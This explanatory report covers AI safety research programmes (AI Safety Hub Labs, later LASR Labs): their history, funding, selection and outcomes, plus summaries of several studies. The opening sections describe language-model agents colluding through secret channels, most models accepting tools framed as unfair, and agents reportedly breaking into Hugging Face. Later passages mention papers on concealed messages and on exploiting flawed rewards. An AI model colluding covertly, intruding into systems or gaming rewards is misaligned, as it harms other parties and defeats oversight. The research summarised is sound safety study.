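Rose and colleagues argue that the 2023 definition fits language models badly because it needs a utility for each agent, and it isn't clear that language models have consistent utilities. They give the example of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. The agents did not obviously gain anything for themselves, and none of them lost, but the break-in mattered because it harmed Hugging Face. Rose and colleagues also require colluders to communicate, since otherwise they would merely be coordinating, but observing another agent's past actions counts as communication.

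The objection about utility is less serious when the agents play a game with a score. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) applied the weak definition to language models, using game points as rewards. They left out the strong version because language models do not necessarily play Nash equilibria. In one of their games, players bluff about their cards and challenge each other's bluffs. When two players had a secret channel, their average score per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the other players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06. This satisfies the weak definition, though the other players lost far less than the colluders gained.

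Ten of the 12 models accepted both a secret channel and a secret strategy hint at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described them as unfair to other players. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused this offer but often accepted the same tools when it no longer mentioned unfairness. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, found that language model agents often planned in their messages to collude but then did not, so messages alone are weak evidence of harm.

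Hammond has continued to work on the subject. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict.

### Which features fine-tuning uses

Cirstea's team studied a reward that distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones on every prompt but does not determine what the model will learn from it. Cruz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue film reviews in either a positive or a negative tone. A *target feature* in the prompt determined which tone earned the reward. A *spurious feature* often appeared together with the target but had no effect on the reward.

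In one task, the target was a high rating at the start of the prompt and the spurious feature was the word "review" after it. The team controlled how often the two came apart through *p*, the share of training prompts that contained only the spurious feature. The rest were split evenly between prompts with both features and prompts with neither. For 1,000 prompts and p = 0.05, this gives:

| Features present | Example opening | Rewarded tone | Training prompts |
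|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "9/10 review:" | Positive | 475 |
| Neither | "2/10:" | Negative | 475 |
| Spurious only | "2/10 review:" | Negative | 50 |
| Target only | "9/10:" | Positive | 0 |

A model that ignores the rating and looks only for the word "review" would choose the right tone for 950 of these prompts. The 50 spurious-only prompts are the only evidence against this shortcut, which is why the team called *p* the evidence. Target-only prompts appeared only in testing.

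The team expected a model to rely on whichever feature was easier to detect after pre-training. It measured this *extractability* by training a probe to recognise each feature and calculating the minimum description length, roughly the number of bits needed to communicate the correct labels with the probe's help. A probe that learns quickly needs few bits. The ratio of the spurious feature's length to the target's is above 1 when the target is easier to extract.

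Charles Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that extractability and evidence predict which features a model uses after supervised fine-tuning. Cruz and colleagues tested whether the same holds for reinforcement learning. The reward was a sentiment model's score for how positive each text was, reversed when the target feature was absent.

At p = 0, the two features always appear together in training, so the reward does not favor either one. The models still did better on spurious-only and target-only test prompts when the target was relatively easy to extract. That supports the hypothesis, although the main experiment had only six tasks.

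When the target was harder to extract, the model needed more evidence before it earned a high reward on spurious-only prompts:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | p = 0.01 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | p = 0.05 |
| Even number of spaces early in the prompt | A dash at the start | 0.19 | p = 0.5 |

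With 24,576 training prompts, these thresholds correspond to about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 counterexamples. For the easiest targets, the models did well at every value of *p*. The order fits the hypothesis, but extractability may not be the whole explanation, because the first two thresholds differ by a factor of five even though their ratios are close enough that the margins of error overlap.

The third threshold may not show that the model learned the target. At p = 0.5, only a quarter of the training prompts contain the target, so a model that always writes negative text would choose the right tone 75% of the time and do perfectly well on spurious-only prompts. The team suspected something like this had happened, because the model's reward fell sharply on prompts with both features when there was a lot of evidence against the dash.

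Results on target-only prompts were mixed too. In the rating task, more evidence against the word "review" led the model to use the rating, even when "review" was missing. In most other tasks, more evidence against the shortcut did not lead the model to use the target. The model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of training prompt, and so learned no response to a fourth. Counterexamples to a shortcut can therefore stop a model from using it without teaching the intended rule.

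The team found a similar pattern in a simpler setting, where a model with 15 million parameters had to write rising or falling sequences of digits. The spurious feature was a 2 in the prompt. When the target was a 1 in the prompt, which was about as easy to extract as the 2, the model earned a reward of more than 0.9 out of 1 with p = 0.1. When the target was a match between the first and last digits, the model never earned a high reward on spurious-only or target-only prompts at the same p.

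All of these results depend on which runs the team kept. The team discarded any run where the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, because it judged that training had failed, and did not report how many runs this removed. It pointed out that developers also throw away failed models. But because of this filtering, the results describe what a model learns when fine-tuning works, and give little information about how often it fails or what the failures look like.

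The largest model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, which was small by 2023 standards. The team lacked the hardware to measure extractability in it, so they used the values from the smaller GPT-2.

Dashes and film ratings are very different from the deceptive policies that motivated the project. If the results carry over, a model would be more likely to learn a deceptive strategy when pre-training had already made the relevant concepts easy to extract. AI Safety Hub cautioned that the fine-tuning in these experiments was short compared with pre-training. A longer run could teach a model concepts such as deception, or knowledge of its own training, even if they were hard to extract at the start.

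## From AI Safety Hub Labs to LASR Labs in London

When AI Safety Hub (2023) summarised the five projects that November, it was looking for supervisors and organisers for a 2024 round. The next call for applicants came out in spring 2024 under a new name, London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs. The call described the programme as "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs" and required everyone to work full time in London.

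Erin Robertson and Joe Hardie posted the LASR Labs call for summer 2024. According to Coefficient Giving's *Erin Robertson* profile, Robertson founded and co-directed Arcadia Impact, a charity that helps people into AI safety work, and ran LASR Labs there. Hardie was the other co-director. In an undated interview, probably from 2025, Hardie told Gaspar, who blogs about building fields like AI safety, that Arcadia began by supporting effective altruism groups at London universities. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.) Brandon Riggs posted a later LASR Labs call, but Riggs's role is unclear.

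At least one organiser may have stayed on. A participant in the summer 2024 round thanked "Erin and Charlie" for finding good mentors. Charlie was presumably Charlie Griffin, who helped manage the 2023 projects.

Neither AI Safety Hub nor LASR Labs seems to have explained the change publicly. AI Safety Hub needed new organisers, and Arcadia already worked in London, which would be enough to explain the handover and the move. It is also unclear whether AI Safety Hub closed or only gave up this programme, and whether its director, Julia Karbing, had any part in the handover.

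The new organisers had much more money. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* grant was £230,010, about six times its earlier grant for Safety Labs. Arcadia received a larger grant of £1,256,600, which Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact* page dates to October 2024, for an office, student groups and AI safety projects including LASR Labs. Arcadia became a registered charity only on 27 February 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Arcadia Impact* entry, when the second London round had already started.

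Hardie described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as very positive but saw a serious risk in relying on one funder. The ties became closer in May 2026, when Robertson joined Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, to work on technical AI safety.

LASR Labs is unrelated to the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a UK government partnership with the same initials. The government launched that laboratory in November 2024, after LASR Labs had taken its name, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* page.

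### How the rounds compare

| Round | Dates | Length | Place | Pay and expenses | Team size | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Not stated | 12 weeks, part or full time | Probably Oxford | Unpaid | 4–5 | Not stated |
| Summer 2024 | 1 July to 20 September | 12 weeks, full time | London | Travel, weekday lunch and dinner | 4 | Form, technical test, interview |
| Spring 2025 | 10 February to 9 May | 13 weeks, full time | London | £11,000, food, travel | 3–4 | Form, work test, interview |
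| Summer 2025 | 28 July to 24 October | 13 weeks, full time | London | £11,000, food, travel | 3–4 | Form, skills assessment, interview |
| Summer 2026 | 20 July to 16 October | 13 weeks, full time | London | £11,000, food, travel | 3–4 | Form, skills assessment, interview |
| Winter 2027 | 11 January to 9 April | 13 weeks, full time | London | £15,000, food, flights | 3–4 | Form, skills assessment, interview |

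There was also a winter 2026 round, which was under way when LASR Labs called for applicants for that summer.

The London rounds take place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that also houses organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Participants can therefore meet possible employers where they work, which was presumably harder in 2023.

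For people without savings, the summer 2024 terms may have been worse than the 2023 ones. LASR Labs offered travel expenses and ten meals a week but mentioned no stipend, and a full-time programme left little time for a paid job. The £11,000 stipend began with the spring 2025 round. Over thirteen weeks, that is equivalent to £44,000 a year, and the £15,000 stipend for winter 2027 is equivalent to £60,000. The whole Safety Labs grant would have covered only three stipends of £11,000.

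Help with visas also improved. In 2024, participants without the right to work in the UK had to arrange their own visas, with letters of recommendation from the organisers. By 2026, LASR Labs was supporting applications through an official exchange scheme.

Each London round opens with a week in which participants study and criticise project proposals. There were about 12 proposals in 2024 and "a handful" in later rounds. Participants then state their preferences, and the organisers form the teams. In summer 2024 the opening week left 11 weeks for research. Since 2025 it has been followed by 12 weeks of research, which accounts for the extra week in the table.

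The first week is meant to develop "research taste", or judgement about which projects are worth doing. In its call for winter 2027, LASR Labs argued that a team can carry out a project well and still achieve little, because some questions matter far more than others. LASR Labs says this skill often takes years to learn, so a week is short, but participants at least have to compare several projects before committing to one.

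### Who gets in

Hardie said that LASR Labs received about 500 applications for one round and hired contractors to help read them. The number of people accepted in that round is unknown. If it was 20, as with the five teams of four in 2024, LASR Labs accepted about one applicant in 25.

The entry requirements have also risen. In 2024 LASR Labs asked for "at least some machine learning experience", but by summer 2025 it wanted machine learning engineering experience. Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, writing to a mailing list for women in machine learning, asked for around two years in a relevant postgraduate programme or industry job. Hardie said that most participants already understood AI safety fairly well and wanted to work on it, and that many had taken an introductory course.

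LASR Labs still accepts complete beginners to the field. It has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. But the typical participant seems to be further along than the "early-career researchers" AI Safety Hub had in mind.

At least two of the five supervisors in 2023 were doctoral students. Most LASR Labs supervisors now come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models), Apollo Research and leading UK universities.

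### From starting research to reducing risk

AI Safety Hub started Labs to get people working on AI safety. In its first call, LASR Labs had a similarly modest aim, which was for small teams to publish a paper and a blog post that contributed to the field. By October 2024, LASR Labs aimed to reduce the risk of "loss of control" to advanced AI, where people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. In its 2026 calls, LASR Labs broadened this aim to reducing existential risk, which covers human extinction and other permanent catastrophes.

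Projects now have to address a concrete threat model, meaning a specific account of how AI could cause such a disaster. Most of the 2023 projects could probably have met this requirement, since their teams already cited deception or collusion as reasons for their work. The comparison of 17 ways to write down a goal would have had more trouble meeting it. It was also theoretical, while LASR Labs has looked for people who are excited about empirical work.

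LASR Labs still aims to help people into the field. Open Philanthropy described it as a way to help people move into full-time AI safety careers, and LASR Labs offers applicants the same help in its winter 2027 call. This aim can conflict with producing useful papers when the organisers choose whom to admit. Applicants who are already strong researchers are more likely to produce a useful paper in 12 weeks, but they probably need the programme less.

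### Why a team, and why a paper

Many programmes for new AI safety researchers pair each person with a mentor. LASR Labs instead has every team work towards a paper, on the grounds that a published result is evidence that someone can do research. This argument is reasonable for people changing careers, because employers can read the paper and, if a workshop or conference accepted it, independent reviewers have judged it.

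The main arguments for teams are accountability and speed. People are less likely to lose focus when three others depend on their work, and one 2024 participant wrote that working in a team had made the research go faster. Teams also need fewer supervisors. In 2023, five were enough for 22 people, who would have had 22 separate projects if they had been mentored individually.

On the other hand, a paper with four or more authors is weaker evidence about each of them. An employer cannot easily tell who had the main idea and who ran the experiments without asking the supervisor. A 12-week deadline also favours questions that a team can answer in that time, which include some important ones. A participant who spent the 12 weeks finding out that a promising idea fails might learn as much but have nothing to publish.

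### The papers

By spring 2024, LASR Labs reported that four of the five 2023 papers had been accepted at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR, up from three in November. The three earlier acceptances were all at NeurIPS workshops, and the deception paper does not seem to have found a venue, so the fourth, at the ICLR conference, must be the theoretical paper by Subramani and colleagues.

All five papers from summer 2024 reached NeurIPS workshops, according to LASR Labs. Three were about the internal workings of language models. The other two covered subjects close to those of 2023. *Hidden in Plain Text* dealt with language models that collude through concealed messages, and *Honesty to Subterfuge* dealt with models that learn to exploit a flawed reward.

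The 2025 results are stronger because they include papers at the main NeurIPS conference, not just its workshops. LASR Labs reported three papers there, one chosen for an oral presentation. It also reported a best paper award at a workshop of ICML, another large conference, and wrote that NeurIPS had accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 round. If all three NeurIPS papers came from that round, the round produced six papers.

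Anyone can check these acceptances, which makes them the most reliable of the programme's results. But they are hard to compare from year to year because LASR Labs reported workshop acceptances for 2024, main conference papers for spring 2025, and no acceptance rate for summer 2025. A team can also try another workshop if the first one rejects its paper.

An acceptance is mainly a judgement that the work is sound and interesting to other researchers. It is little evidence that the work makes AI safer, and LASR Labs itself justifies its opening week by arguing that projects of equal quality can differ greatly in importance. Hardie said other safety papers had cited some of the 2024 work, which is a more relevant sign, but he gave no numbers.

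### What happened to the participants

In spring 2024, about half a year after the 2023 round, three of its participants were working at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and a fourth was on the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. These four made up 18% of the round's 22 participants. LASR Labs added that "several others" were still working with their supervisors or doing AI safety research in PhD programmes. The number doing neither is unknown.

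Four such jobs is a good result for an unpaid summer programme, though the timing must have helped. The UK government had set up the institute only in November 2023, and it had many posts to fill.

LASR Labs did not name the four, but parts of some other participants' later careers are known. Felix Hofstätter, from the deception team, went on to Apollo Research and now appears on LASR Labs' list of current and past supervisors. Two teammates, Thomson and Bartak, worked with their supervisor again on the 2024 character traits paper.

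In 2026 LASR Labs began to advertise that 90% of alumni had "gone on to work in AI safety/security". This is much higher than the 18% but does not contradict it, because the 18% covered two employers shortly after one round. LASR Labs did not say how many alumni there were, how many it had heard from, or what counted as working in the field. A permanent job at Google DeepMind and a three-month contract might count equally. It is also unclear how PhD students were counted, since LASR Labs accepts people partway through a doctorate and some may have returned to their earlier research.

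The figure was also 90% in both 2026 calls, although the winter 2026 round finished between them. Either the new alumni did about as well as the earlier ones or LASR Labs had not updated the number.

Even an exact figure would not show how much difference the programme made. Suppose 90 of 100 participants end up in AI safety. If 80 of them would have got there anyway, the programme made the difference for 10 people, and if only 40 would have, it made the difference for 50. LASR Labs picks a small share of its applicants for technical skill, and most of them already want to enter the field, so the first case is more plausible than it would be for an open course. Hofstätter, for example, had won a grant for six months of research before joining Labs.

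LASR Labs could get a better estimate by following up the applicants it interviewed and narrowly rejected, and comparing them with its participants. It would need data from several rounds, because each round is small. The comparison would still understate the value of having any such programme, because some rejected applicants would have joined similar ones, such as MATS or Pivotal.

After summer 2024, participants rated their likelihood of recommending LASR Labs at 9.25 out of 10 on average. The net promoter score, which is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or below, was +75, so at least three quarters of those who replied gave a 9 or 10. LASR Labs did not report how many replied. The ratings are good evidence that participants found the summer worthwhile, but they can't easily know what would have happened without it.
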